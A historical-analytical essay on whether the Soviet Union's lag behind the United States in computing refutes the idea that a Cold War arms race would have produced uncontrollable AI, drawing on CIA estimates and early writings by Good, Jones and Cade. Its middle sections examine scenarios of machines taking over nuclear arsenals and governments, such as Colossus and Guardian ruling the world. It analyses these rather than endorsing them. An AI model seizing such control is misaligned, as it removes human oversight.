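# Did the Soviet Union lag too far behind in computing for a Cold War AI arms race?

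## The two computer industries and how a lag is measured

The Soviet Union had its first stored-program computer running in 1951, two years after Britain and one year after the United States. By the early 1980s, its factories were copying American machines from the previous decade. This widening lag matters to the race claim, the view some writers have held since the 1960s that rivalry between the two superpowers would push one or both into building machine intelligence they could not control. One answer, the reply from backwardness, is that the Soviet Union was too far behind in computing for there to be a race.

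In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole industries with "self-teaching computers", according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Whether Soviet backwardness answers such fears depends partly on how far behind the country was. A government three years behind can hope to catch up, and its rival can reasonably fear that it will, but a fifteen-year gap makes both the hope and the fear less reasonable. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the fullest American estimate, put the Soviet lag at three years for one component and more than ten for another at the same date.

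### From the first machines to 1991

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. The first Soviet one was the MESM, which 12 designers and 15 technicians under Sergei Lebedev finished in Kiev in December 1951, according to *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001), a history drawn from Soviet archives. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, judged the MESM close to the state of the art. In a secret decree of January 1950, the government had already ordered the much larger BESM from the Academy of Sciences and the similarly ambitious Strela, also much larger than the MESM, from the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction. The Strela won the contest for serial production, and the ministry built seven.

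In the same years the Soviet press was attacking cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The campaign began in May 1950 with an article by Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, who knew the subject from an issue of *Time* and had not read the book by its American founder, Norbert Wiener. Soviet libraries withdrew the book. Goodman called the political suppression of computing under Stalin "something of a myth", and the decree of January 1950 supports him, though writers have often blamed the campaign for the later lag. Gerovitch found a narrower effect, in that Soviet specialists protected their machines by presenting them as giant calculators, avoided biology and economics, and even wrote "storage" instead of "memory".

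Stalin died in 1953. In August 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had printed some of the attacks on cybernetics, published a defence of the field signed by three leading figures in military computing. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Most Soviet research on AI later came under the heading of cybernetics.

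The large Soviet machines of the 1960s were still mainly for engineers and physicists. The M-20 went into production at the end of the 1950s, its transistor version, the M-220, appeared in 1964, and the BESM-6 followed in 1965. A first family of compatible computers for office work, the Ural-10 series, disappointed its users. In December 1967 a deputy minister announced another family, the Unified System, or Ryad. The Soviet Union and its partners in Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, adopted the design of IBM's System/360 for it. Prototypes appeared in 1971. A second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, went into production in the late 1970s, alongside the SM series, a family of smaller computers based on designs by Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

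William McHenry, an American business professor, visited the Soviet Union three times in 1990 and told Garfinkel (1991) that the country had the full range of computers, from microcomputers to high-speed machines. The economy was breaking down. In June 1991 *The Soviet computer industry*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, described it as in "confusion and shambles". The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

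### Ministries, institutes and firms

In the United States, competing companies built computers. Several of them, including IBM, Burroughs and NCR, had been selling cash registers, adding machines and punched-card equipment for years, so they already had salesmen, repairmen and customers. The armed forces paid for much of the early work, but business offices soon became a huge market. Goodman noted that service for customers with no technical training grew into a major part of the industry.

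The Soviet Union had no such firms. Research institutes designed machines, factories under the ministries produced them, and central planners chose each factory's suppliers and customers. Three ministries mattered most by the 1980s: Radio Industry, which had long built the larger computers; Minpribor, the instrument-making ministry, which built most of the minicomputers; and Electronics Industry, which made the chips. The Academy of Sciences' role was shrinking. Lebedev's Moscow institute, which developed the BESM, passed in 1961 to the state committee that later became the Ministry of the Radio Industry.

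The Academy and the machine-building ministry competed hard over the BESM and the Strela, and used secrecy against each other. An engineer at the Academy's institute complained in 1955 that its staff knew more about research abroad than about the rival bureau's work. But the system lacked competition for customers. Even in 1985, a Soviet manager who wanted a mainframe had to deal with separate state organisations for software, telecommunications, peripherals and preparing the computer room, CNN Money (1985) reported.

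The table lists typical American and Soviet products for the few terms that recur in every comparison of the two industries. The Soviet examples are the ones CIA analysts treated as counterparts or nearest equivalents to the American ones.

| Term | Meaning | American example | Soviet example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | Large general-purpose computer serving a whole organisation | IBM System/370 | Ryad-2 |
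| Minicomputer | Smaller, cheaper computer for a laboratory, factory or department | DEC PDP-11 | SM-4 |
| Supercomputer | One of the fastest machines of its day, for heavy scientific calculation | Cray-1 | None by 1984; Elbrus-2 under development |
| Microprocessor | A computer's processing unit on one chip or a small set of chips | Intel 8080A | K580 |
| Peripherals | Disks, tapes, printers and terminals attached to a computer | IBM 3330-11 disk drive | ES-5080 disk drive |

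Internal memory, unlike a disk or tape, holds what the processor is currently working on. Software means programs, including the operating system, which allocates the machine's memory and other resources.

### Four meanings of "years behind"

The first-delivery lag is the number of years between the first delivery of an American product and that of its Soviet functional equivalent, a product that does the same job. It is the easiest measure because announcements, catalogues and trade fairs supply the dates, but it depends heavily on which products are compared. The Ural-10 series came out at almost the same time as IBM's System/360, in 1964–65, which would mean almost no lag. Goodman argued that the real counterpart was IBM's 1400 series, which had appeared in quantity in 1960–61, and that comparison gives a lag of about four years.

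Volume means how many machines a country makes or has in use. Shilov's *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA* gives counts from Soviet reviews that were secret at the time. A review of March 1955 counted 4 Soviet computers and 2,284 American ones, of which only 170 were large or medium-sized. In 1967 Colonel Anatoly Kitov gave the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, figures of slightly more than 1,000 Soviet computers and nearly 30,000 American ones. The ratio of American to Soviet machines had fallen from about 570 to 1 to less than 30 to 1, but the difference had grown from about 2,300 machines to about 29,000. Kitov told Brezhnev that the lag was quickly getting worse.

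Quality and reliability cover whether the machines work and what help users get when they fail. Kitov called the state of Soviet magnetic tape catastrophic. A separate CIA study of computerised factory management found that after two decades fewer than one in ten enterprises had such a system, and that the equipment enterprises received was slow, unreliable and sometimes obsolete.

Performance for the price is how much computing a given sum buys. It is the least reliable of the four measures for the Soviet Union, because officials set the prices there and no market corrected them.

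Different measures can give very different lags, as a hypothetical example shows. Country A delivers its first machine of some kind in January 1970 and makes 1,000 a year. Country B delivers its equivalent in January 1973 and makes 125 a year. B is three years behind by first delivery. By volume it is ten years behind, because A has 1,000 machines by January 1971 and B has 1,000 only in January 1981. If A's machines never fail and B's are idle half the time, B needs 2,000 machines to do the work of A's first 1,000. It has them in January 1989, eighteen years after A had its 1,000. The lag can also be measured by price. If the cost of a calculation in A halves every two years, and B's 1973 machine calculates at twice A's 1970 cost, then B in 1973 matches A's cost in 1968 and is five years behind.

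Which of these figures matters most for the race claim depends on how dangerous machine intelligence would be developed. A secret state project with priority access to the country's best computers would need only a few of them, so the first-delivery lag would be the relevant measure. The CIA's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had the small number of computers it needed for high-priority work, and that other users went short. If the research instead needed hundreds of laboratories experimenting, volume and reliability would matter more, and the Soviet position looks much worse.

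### The CIA's assessment of March 1985

The CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research wrote *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* from information available in early November 1984. The agency classified it secret and released a censored copy in 2010. The document is short and mostly condenses a longer technical report.

The paper compared seven areas of computer technology by first-delivery lag. It used civilian products, in the stated belief that these were a fair guide to the Soviet military's general-purpose computers. It also warned that this method understated the Soviet lag. If volume and quality could have been counted, according to the paper, the American lead would have been "at least several more years" longer. For mainframes, it put the addition at about four years, on top of a first-delivery lag of seven or eight.

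The analysts drew much of their material from openly published Soviet catalogues, journals and export brochures. They also used displays at trade fairs in Leipzig and Budapest, remarks by Soviet scientists and officials, emigrants' accounts, and an evaluation of a Soviet microprocessor that an American firm had received in 1978. They acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the performance figures for the Ryad-2 mainframes by direct access to a machine, and they thought those figures too optimistic. They also said that one of the 20 microprocessors on their list, the K555, might not be a microprocessor. They estimated the output of the Elbrus computer, the most powerful Soviet project, from scientists' comments and the size of the machine.

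These weaknesses bias the estimate in different directions. Boastful brochures make the lag look smaller than it was. Secrecy could make it look larger, if the best machines went to the military and never appeared in a catalogue. This had happened in 1958, when, according to Gerovitch, Lebedev's institute built a missile-defence computer, the M-40, that ran twice as fast as the general-purpose M-20 it finished a few months later. Goodman also pointed out that known Ryad production used only a fraction of Soviet computer-making capacity, and that much of the rest was classified. However, the CIA had information that the civilian and military versions of the Elbrus would differ only in how they were tested by their makers. Civilian machines were therefore probably a better measure of the lag in 1985 than in 1958, but the evidence for this is thin, and the source of the Elbrus claim has been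 redacted.

There are also general reasons for care. Smith's largely admiring *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* describes a closed society where the United States had few human sources and came to rely on aircraft, satellites and intercepted signals. Those methods suited missiles and radars, which stand in the open or give off signals, but a photograph of a chip factory from above could not show how many of its chips were thrown away.

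Policy may also have influenced the 1985 assessment, which warned of a "major technology transfer problem" while Washington was arguing over what American companies should be allowed to sell abroad. A National Academies panel on export controls, which reviewed intelligence of this kind, conceded that filling the gaps in it took judgment and intuition. Still, Cold War intelligence is usually criticized for exaggerating Soviet strength, and that criticism applies less to an estimate of Soviet weakness.

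### Evidence from outside the agency

Western specialists had been following Soviet computing for years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American research institute RAND, catalogued everything then available on the Ryad machines, and Goodman's 1979 history covers the whole period up to then. Their agreement with the CIA is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because they too worked largely from Soviet publications and there were few of them. Goodman, for instance, later led the National Research Council committee whose findings on export controls were reported in *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*. When the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites "Western experts" for a lag of five to ten years or more, it may be relying on the same few people.

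Evidence from hardware is harder to dispute. *An evaluation of the East German RYAD 1040 system* (Koenig, 1976) assessed one of the bloc's machines. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* puts circuit diagrams of Texas Instruments chips next to diagrams of Soviet ones. The agency made the comparison itself, but anyone with the chips could repeat it.

Soviet public sources need the most caution. In November 1953 *Pravda* praised a new tabulator with 110,000 parts and five kilometres of cable without mentioning that it could not multiply or divide. Shilov adds that the designers' later memoirs tend to be nostalgic. Complaints in the same press are more useful, since officials had little to gain by inventing them. Time reported that a vice chairman of the state planning committee had criticized nearly every part of the computer effort in *Pravda*.

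The best check on the CIA's assessment is what Soviet experts told their own leaders in secret. The reviews of 1955 and 1967, written decades before that assessment, both describe a growing lag. But the experts wanted more resources for computing, so they had reason to exaggerate the lag. Mikhail Lavrent'ev, director of the institute that built the BESM, told his staff in September 1950 that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. The following August he complained to the Party's Central Committee about a newspaper article, because a qualified foreign reader would conclude from it that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind.

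## The claim that rivalry would produce dangerous AI, and the reply that there was no rival

The first writers to imagine American and Soviet thinking machines assumed, without giving evidence, that the Soviet Union could build one. Those who reply that the Soviet Union was too far behind in computing reject this assumption. But the early texts differ a good deal in how fully they claim that rivalry would produce dangerous AI, and some contain surprisingly little of that claim.

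### Forecasts, novels and a timeline

The claim first appeared in fiction. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), a character explains that once weapons reach their limits, only the brain that commands them can still be improved, so each side builds strategy machines. The machines keep growing because one that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks nine. Parliaments eventually stop debating the machines' demands for money, because the delay may give the other side a lead.

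I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war. In a short 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he thought the hard step would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machines might instead reach a limit, but thought this unlikely.

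Good gave the superpowers only a few lines. He wrote that sooner or later there should be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. But if the first two arose in America and Russia, the machines need not fight. They could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". The tone is half joking ("Oracles of the world unite!"). He did not describe governments hurrying, or losing control because they hurried, so people who cite the essay as an early warning about an arms race are reading a good deal into it.

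In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two machines also join up, but they end up ruling the world. An American president gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two ask to communicate. Their governments agree, then become alarmed and cut the link. Each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the link. The publisher's summary on Hachette Australia's *Colossus* page gives Guardian "capabilities similar to that of Colossus", and Kirkus Reviews described it as a close relative. Jones needed two well-matched machines for his plot, so their similarity isn't evidence about Soviet industry. But he also put a Soviet spy among the senior American programmers, and spying is one way a weaker industry can keep up.

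The fullest early argument is a passage by Cade, also from 1966. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes it at length. Luke Muehlhauser compiled the timeline while running the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that someone could build machines with superhuman thinking ability. Building one would take a major national effort, and a nation that had made that effort would want to use the machine for major policy decisions. This created what Cade called an "awful dilemma". A government that restricted the machine's information would get poor advice, but one that restricted nothing would in effect surrender the nation to the machine's judgment.

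Rivalry settles the dilemma in Cade's argument. He reasoned that a nation led by a superior intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so somebody was certain to try it, if not in the West then in a country "more accustomed to iron dictatorships". The other major nations would then have to choose between handing control to "mechanical ministers" of their own and submitting to a nation that had already done so. The passage does not name the Soviet Union, but most readers in 1966 would have assumed Cade had it in mind.

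Muehlhauser put *Colossus* and the Cade passage together under the heading that a military arms race for machine superintelligence could accelerate a takeover by machines. He wrote that Cade "argued the same thing" as the novel. The outcomes are roughly the same, but the causes differ more. The governments in the novel give up their weapons because they believe a machine will keep the peace better, and the Americans learn about Guardian only when Colossus is already running. Cade's governments give up control because they expect to lose if they keep it. Good expected the machines to make friends, and the timeline lists his 1962 essay elsewhere, among works on machines that improve themselves. The claim that a Cold War race would produce dangerous AI, as a single argument, is therefore largely a later reconstruction from a novel, a forecast and an essay.

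Later writers stated the general claim more directly. Shulman (2011), answering the hope that humanity might choose to restrict or slow dangerous AI, noted that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage and that an arms race could then work against restraint. A passage from the book *Singularity Rising*, which its author posted under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, adds that the first nation with an obedient superintelligence could shut down its rivals' projects, so those rivals "might go full throttle". By then, writers more often expected the rival to be China.

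### Four premises

Put as an argument about the Cold War, the race claim needs four premises:

1. The fear premise: each superpower would fear that the other might get machine intelligence first.
2. The capacity premise: each superpower could compete.
3. The control premise: competition would lead at least one of them to put into use systems that it could not control.
4. The danger premise: those systems would be capable enough to do great harm.

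The three texts of the 1960s support these premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Good, 1962 | *Colossus*, 1966 | Cade, 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Absent | In the background: both governments build in secret for defence | Stated: nations without a machine face domination |
| Capacity | Supposed: the first two machines may arise in America and Russia | Supposed: the Soviet machine matches the American one | Left open: it takes "a major national effort" |
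| Control | Absent: the machines merge peacefully | Both governments lose control | Stated: governments surrender control to stay competitive |
| Danger | Superhuman machines, perhaps by 1978 | Superhuman machines in the 1990s | Superhuman machines, no date |

Nobody argues for the capacity premise. Good and Jones assume it, and Cade does not say which nations could manage the effort. All three were thinking about what a machine would do once it existed, and had little reason to ask which countries had enough working equipment, such as disk drives, to build one.

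Rivalry could produce dangerous AI through haste or delegation, and a gap between the rivals would affect the two differently. In the first case, a government skips tests because the other side may finish first. In the second, which Lem and Cade described, the machine already works, and the government keeps giving it more decisions because stopping to check its advice takes time that the other side might use. A wide gap should give the leader time to test. The gap would less obviously stop delegation, since a government that is losing in other ways would still want a machine to improve many of its decisions.

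If no machine of the period could have been dangerous, the claim that rivalry would produce dangerous AI fails whatever the Soviet Union could build. The Soviet lag in computing therefore matters to the argument only if a dangerous machine might have been possible, or if the question is how the two governments would have behaved had machine intelligence been achievable.

### The reply from backwardness at its strongest

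The reply, which denies the capacity premise, is easy to think of but hard to find in print. None of the 28 comments on Muehlhauser's timeline mentions Soviet computing. One commenter complained that the list ignored the many qualified people who doubted the whole scenario. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticized it before 1993, nobody named anyone.

The comments on Muehlhauser's companion history, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, do not mention the Soviet lag either, and one suggests there may have been a rival. It quotes D. F. Parkhill, who in 1966 described a vast military computer system taking shape in the United States. Parkhill thought the Soviet Union was "conceivably" developing its own version, and he imagined the two systems connected under the United Nations to keep the peace, much as Good had. The reply that there was no rival is therefore a reconstruction from facts that a defender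 could use.

A defender of the reply that there was no rival would probably begin with the number of computers on each side. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a popular history, reports a January 1970 census that found 5,500 computers in operation in the Soviet Union, 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. The United States had about eleven computers for every Soviet one, and Western Europe had more than four. The best Soviet design of the time, the BESM-6, did little to change this, because factories built only about 350 over the next twenty years.

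The Soviet figure is about five times the one Kitov gave Brezhnev in 1967. Soviet factories are unlikely to have built computers that fast, so the two counts probably used different definitions of a computer. Either way, the United States had more than ten times as many.

The next and stronger step in the argument concerns copying. From the end of 1967 the Soviet Union based its main family of computers on IBM's. A country that copies can follow the leader by three years or ten, but it cannot get to a new kind of machine first. In 1978, the year Good had guessed for the intelligence explosion, Soviet factories were beginning to produce machines modelled on a line that IBM had announced in 1970. If machine intelligence needed the best hardware of its day, the United States would have had it first by a comfortable margin, and American leaders who understood this would have had no reason to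 rush.

People who accept the reply that there was no rival may have either a strong or a weak version in mind. The strong version holds that no race was possible because the Soviet Union could not have produced a dangerous machine at any time when it would have mattered. If that is true, the capacity premise is false and the race claim fails. The weak version holds only that any race would have been one-sided and slower than a race between equals. This is much easier to defend, but it doesn't refute most of the race claim, which requires only that one superpower lose control of what it builds. A slower race would make that less likely if the leader used the extra time to take precautions, but it might use the time for something else.

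An invented example shows how much the strong version depends on copying. Suppose that each country's date of reaching machine intelligence is spread around its expected value with a standard deviation of five years, and that the two dates are independent. If the Soviet Union is expected to arrive three years later than the United States, it still has about a 34 per cent chance of arriving first. With a lag of seven years the chance is about 16 per cent, which might well be enough to make an American president hurry, and with fifteen years it is about 2 per cent. But if Soviet progress comes from copying American machines, the dates are not independent. An American delay also delays the Soviet project, so the chance of a Soviet surprise falls towards zero even when the lag is short. The strong version can therefore hold with a lag of only a few years if the Soviet Union could only follow,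 but it needs a very long lag if Soviet research was independent.

The count of machines is weaker evidence than it looks, since one secret project would have needed only a few. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* notes that the BESM-6 went to the best-funded laboratories and to military bases, where such a project would have been. The ratio of eleven to one is better evidence about Soviet offices and factories, and about how many young programmers could spend their evenings experimenting.

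### Were computers ever a race?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument that does not depend on Soviet weakness. He was answering people who oppose slowing AI down because China might then "win". He argued that electricity, cars and computers made inventors rich and turned a few cities into industrial centres, but hardly changed the balance of power, and that all developed countries now have all three. He allowed a possible exception for computers in the brief period when codebreaking machines were deciphering German messages.

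Alexander thinks some technologies do lead to races. His main example is nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have. A country that is behind in stealth aircraft, by contrast, has planes that are slightly less stealthy. He expects AI to be more like the aircraft unless a machine passes some threshold and then improves itself extremely fast. Otherwise, he thinks, a country that falls behind can "just steal the tech and catch up".

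Alexander also concludes that the Cold War had no computer race, but his reason conflicts with the reply. The reply is that the Soviet Union was too far behind to compete, while Alexander says that gaps in ordinary technologies do not matter much because the country behind can close them. A defender of the reply who relies on his conclusion must also accept his claim that catching up is easy, and that claim undermines the argument that the Soviet Union could not compete.

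The Soviet record is also a fair test of his claim, and it counts against it. Taking the technology and catching up was close to official policy from 1967, but the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was still seven or eight years behind in mainframes in the mid-1980s. Copying kept the country making the same kind of computers as the Americans but did not let it catch up.

It is also unclear whether the balance of power stayed the same. Leese, in *Cold War Computer Arms Race*, describes how an American-led coalition withheld computer technology from the Soviet Union, which bought and stole what it could. Under President Reagan, the United States then openly demonstrated computerized weapons lethal enough to threaten the Soviet advantage in numbers. Leese wants to show that a similar strategy could deter China and Russia today, so he has some reason to rate its past success highly, and an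 advantage that no war tested is hard to measure. Alexander could also reply that he already accepts that such technologies might tip "a badly timed war". Still, a military disadvantage that lasts for decades matters a great deal to the balance of power, even if everyone has computers in the end.

His argument has a more basic limit when applied to the race claim, because it is about ordinary computers, while Good was writing about a machine that designs its successor and improves enormously every month. Alexander makes an exception for that case, which he accepts would be a real race. He may well be right that such an explosion is unlikely. But that is a reason to doubt that the AI would be dangerous, or that the winner would gain so much, and it has nothing to do with the state of Soviet industry. He also thinks that winning would do little good if an explosion did happen, because nobody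 would have time to correct the machine's faults between one level of ability and the next. Lem and Cade would have agreed with him about that.

His distinction helps answer how long a lag is too long. If a lead in machine intelligence becomes permanent within months, a rival two years behind is already out of the race, and the strong version is true for almost any lag. If the lead erodes slowly, as with aircraft, a rival ten years behind may still matter, but arriving first is worth less, so there is less reason to be reckless. The race claim is most troubling when the prize looks decisive and neither side knows who is closer to it.

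### Three answers

One objection to this reply is that the lag was uneven, or that the Soviet Union could have avoided it. The CIA's estimates of the lag varied widely from one component to another, and an average is a poor guide to a project that gets first pick of resources. The precedent is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States did, despite a much poorer industrial base. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilárd and the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, attributes that speed to "immense espionage" against the American project.

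The bomb is a limited precedent for computing, because a bomb project needs a few dozen kilograms of special metal and a design that works once, while a computer industry has to make millions of good components year after year. Stealing a circuit diagram does not provide the skill of the people on the production line. The reply that there was no rival can be answered only if the Soviet Union was close behind in the areas that machine intelligence would have depended on.

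Another answer is that the Soviet Union could not compete, but that this would not have prevented a race, because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States might not have rushed to build the bomb at all if so many scientists had not pressed for it and volunteered, and that their effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Szilárd and his colleagues feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one, and the American project continued after this became known. Applied to computers, the argument requires only that each superpower believe the other could compete, whether or not it actually could.

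There is some evidence of such fears on the Soviet side. According to Nautilus, the Soviet military saw the risk of being left behind and pursued computing in secret while the press ridiculed American ideas about military robots. But that fear was about computers in general, and the Americans really were ahead. American beliefs matter more to the race claim, because only the United States could build the most advanced machines. A mistaken belief about Soviet computers was also less likely to last than one about wartime German physics, which was hidden behind a front line. Soviet computers appeared in catalogues and at trade fairs, where anyone could see how old the designs were.

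The remaining answer to the reply is that a power that is behind may be the more reckless one. A leader several years ahead has time to test its machines, but a follower that does everything carefully will certainly come second. If second place looks disastrous, the follower has a reason to skip the tests. Formal models of technology races study this trade-off. Cade's dilemma is another form of it, in which the nation facing domination has the most to gain from removing the limits on its machine's information and authority. On this view, a wide gap might reduce the danger from Washington but increase the danger from Moscow.

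But a reckless government could only bring about the machine takeover that Good's successors had in mind if it had a capable machine. Handing its missiles over to a bad computer would be a different danger. This answer is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If the Soviet Union was close behind, it had less reason to gamble, and if it was far enough behind to be desperate, it may have had no machine worth gambling on. Both answers could hold if the Soviet Union was close in a few military systems and desperate overall, which is possible but needs evidence. The answer from beliefs avoids this problem because it works even if the Soviet Union had nothing at all.

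The disagreement comes down to a handful of factual questions:

- How far behind was the Soviet Union in the machines and components that a priority AI project would have used, and was that gap growing? A short lag there would rescue the capacity premise even if everyone else in the country went without.
- Did the lag follow from particular decisions, such as copying IBM, or from the way the planned economy worked? If a few decisions caused it, the strong version describes a piece of luck, and different leaders might have produced a real rival.
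- How good was Soviet AI research, and was anything on either side heading towards a dangerous machine? If nothing was, the race claim fails for a reason that has little to do with Soviet backwardness.
- What did each government believe about the other's computers, and did it spend money or change policy because of it? Fears that stayed in memos are weak support for the answer from beliefs.
- Did the Soviet Union, knowing that it was behind, give its computers more authority over weapons and the economy than the United States did, or less?
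- Does a longer lead make the leader more careful by a greater amount than it makes the follower careless? The weak version of the reply is reassuring only if it does.

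## Mainframes, minicomputers and supercomputers

Soviet designers came closest to the Americans in the 1960s with the BESM-6, a large scientific computer that passed its state tests in 1967 and went into series production in 1968. *Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott 1993), a dissertation based on about a hundred interviews and visits to nearly all the institutes involved, put its speed at one million operations a second. The fastest American machine, Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600, had come out in 1964 and ran at three million, or nearer two million by some accounts. The BESM-6 was therefore between a third and half as fast and came three years later, but it was about ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet computer.

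The Moscow factory built about 355 BESM-6s, but took well over a decade to do it. Control Data sold roughly a hundred 6600s within a few years and then moved on to a better machine. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Moscow made five BESM-6s in 1968 and ten in each of the next two years, bringing the total to 32 by the end of 1970.

In 1969 Control Data released the 7600, which was more than ten times as fast as the BESM-6. Soviet designers had plans for several successors, but none was ready to build. The Ministry of the Radio Industry was tooling up its factories for the Ryad mainframes and could not also produce both of the main candidates, the BESM-10 and the Elbrus. It chose the Elbrus, the more ambitious of the two, which took more than ten years to reach series production. A smaller group at the same institute built a stopgap, the AS-6, using the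 parts and methods of the BESM-6. The AS-6 ran at five million operations a second and was ready for the joint Apollo–Soyuz space flight of 1975, but the factory made only about 15. According to Wolcott, many customers preferred to wait for the Elbrus, and the institute encouraged them to.

So the Soviet Union took about eleven years to match the speed of the CDC 6600, although the BESM-6 came only three years after it. Measured by speed rather than by date of first delivery, the Soviet lag in the fastest machines was already long by the mid-1970s.

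The M-10, a parallel computer with an average speed of more than five million operations a second, may shorten the lag a little. Its designer, M. A. Kartsev, published a description of it in May 1979. Up to seven M-10s could work together, and the CIA thought the M-10 might have been the most powerful computer in the country before the newest Ryads. Its late appearance in print suggests that Western analysts could miss a fast machine for years. Wolcott accepted that there were "undoubtedly secret military projects" he knew nothing about, but argued they could have had little influence on Soviet computing as a whole. This defends his dissertation well but helps less with the claim about an arms race, for which one exceptional machine might be enough. However, Soviet military designers depended on the same chip factories as the designers of the Elbrus, whose main customers were also military,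 so a secret computer far ahead of the Elbrus is unlikely.

### Two generations of Ryad

Ministries and factories needed mainframes to keep accounts and records, and the Soviet Union and its allies copied IBM's. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and the first copies, called Ryads, followed in about 1972. The second generation, Ryad-2, reached customers from 1977. The CIA put the lag in mainframes at seven to eight years. This held for both generations, so by this measure the lag hardly changed between the early 1970s and the end of the decade.

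This was better than the agency had expected. In 1971 its analysts had written that if the Soviet Union could buy Western production equipment, by 1975 it might be making a copy of a computer that American industry had mastered in 1964.

The largest models did worse. The ES-1060 was supposed to be the top model of the first Ryad generation, but its fast circuits overheated, and it was delayed until the second. The CIA dated its first delivery to 1978, thirteen years after the first System/360. Time's *Soviet Union* reported that the top Ryad design, not yet in use, would perform 1.5 million operations a second. Control Data's 7600 of 1969, later renamed the Cyber 76, performed up to 12 million.

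The CIA added about four years to its estimate of the lag to account for quantity, quality and performance for the price. This addition applied to users in general, so priority users were seven or eight years behind and everyone else eleven or twelve. Low output helps explain the difference. The Soviet Union and its partners had hoped to have 35,000 Ryads at work by 1980. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* reports that they made about 5,000 in the first five years, while IBM sold about 35,000 machines. It calls all the IBM machines System/360s, but IBM had replaced that line by then, so the figure probably includes the System/370. The 5,000 Ryads were the output of six countries, and the Soviet Union did not get all of them.

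### Minicomputers

The lag in minicomputers was shorter. The first SM machines arrived four to six years after their Hewlett-Packard and DEC originals, and one later model, the SM-5, may have been only three years behind. The SM-3 and SM-4 could run DEC's programs unchanged, but the SM-1 and SM-2 could not run Hewlett-Packard's, which denied their users the main benefit of copying an old design.

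The weak point was output. In 1979 a Soviet official admitted to problems with yield and reliability on the SM production line, and hoped it would make 1,000 machines a year by 1982. A 1981 forecast for the Kiev plant was higher, but no more than a few thousand a year. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed around the world by the end of 1981, after about ten years of production. Soviet factories would have needed about a century to make that many at 1,000 a year, or about 33 years at 3,000 a year. DEC was also only one of several American manufacturers, while the SM was the main minicomputer series for the whole Soviet Union.

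The next step up was a minicomputer that handled 32 binary digits at a time instead of 16. DEC introduced its first, the VAX, in 1978. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989), a book by an American Marine officer, cites a 1985 report that a Soviet producer had begun making a less powerful equivalent. This seven-year lag is longer than the one for 16-bit machines and fits the CIA's prediction that the gap would grow. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the lag for computer hardware as a whole at four to ten years.

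### The Cray-1 and the Elbrus-1

Cray Research delivered the first Cray-1 in 1976. It was a vector machine, meaning that one instruction could process a long row of numbers. Its clock ticked every 12.5 billionths of a second and it could produce two results per tick, so its peak speed was 160 million results a second.

The Elbrus-1 passed its state tests in 1979. Its designers sought speed by having up to ten processors share one memory and divide the work. A Soviet brochure rated the machine at 1.5 million operations a second with one processor, 3 million with two, 5.5 million with four and 12 million with ten. The CIA considered all four figures optimistic. Even by the brochure's figures, the Cray-1 was about 13 times as fast as a ten-processor Elbrus-1 and 107 times as fast as a single-processor one.

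The second ratio applied in practice. A source told the agency in 1982 that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had one processor, except one that had two. The analysts suspected that the institute had no operating system that could manage more than two processors.

But both ratios compare different units. The Cray's 160 million are floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The Elbrus figures include instructions of every kind, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two values or jumping to another part of the program. Soviet engineers measured them with a Gibson mix, a standard blend of instructions that IBM also used. A floating-point multiplication is usually more work than a simple instruction, so a machine can have a lower rating in floating-point operations than in instructions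 of every kind. The Cray figure is also a maximum that real programs seldom approach, while the figure from the mix is meant to be typical.

The later Elbrus-2 was rated both ways, which allows a rough conversion. Each of its processors performed about 12.5 million operations a second on the mix, and Wolcott cites a calculated peak of 9.4 million floating-point operations a second. The Elbrus-1 had almost the same design, but its clock was less than a fifth as fast. One of its processors should therefore have peaked at less than 1.9 million floating-point operations a second, making the Cray-1 at least 85 times as fast.

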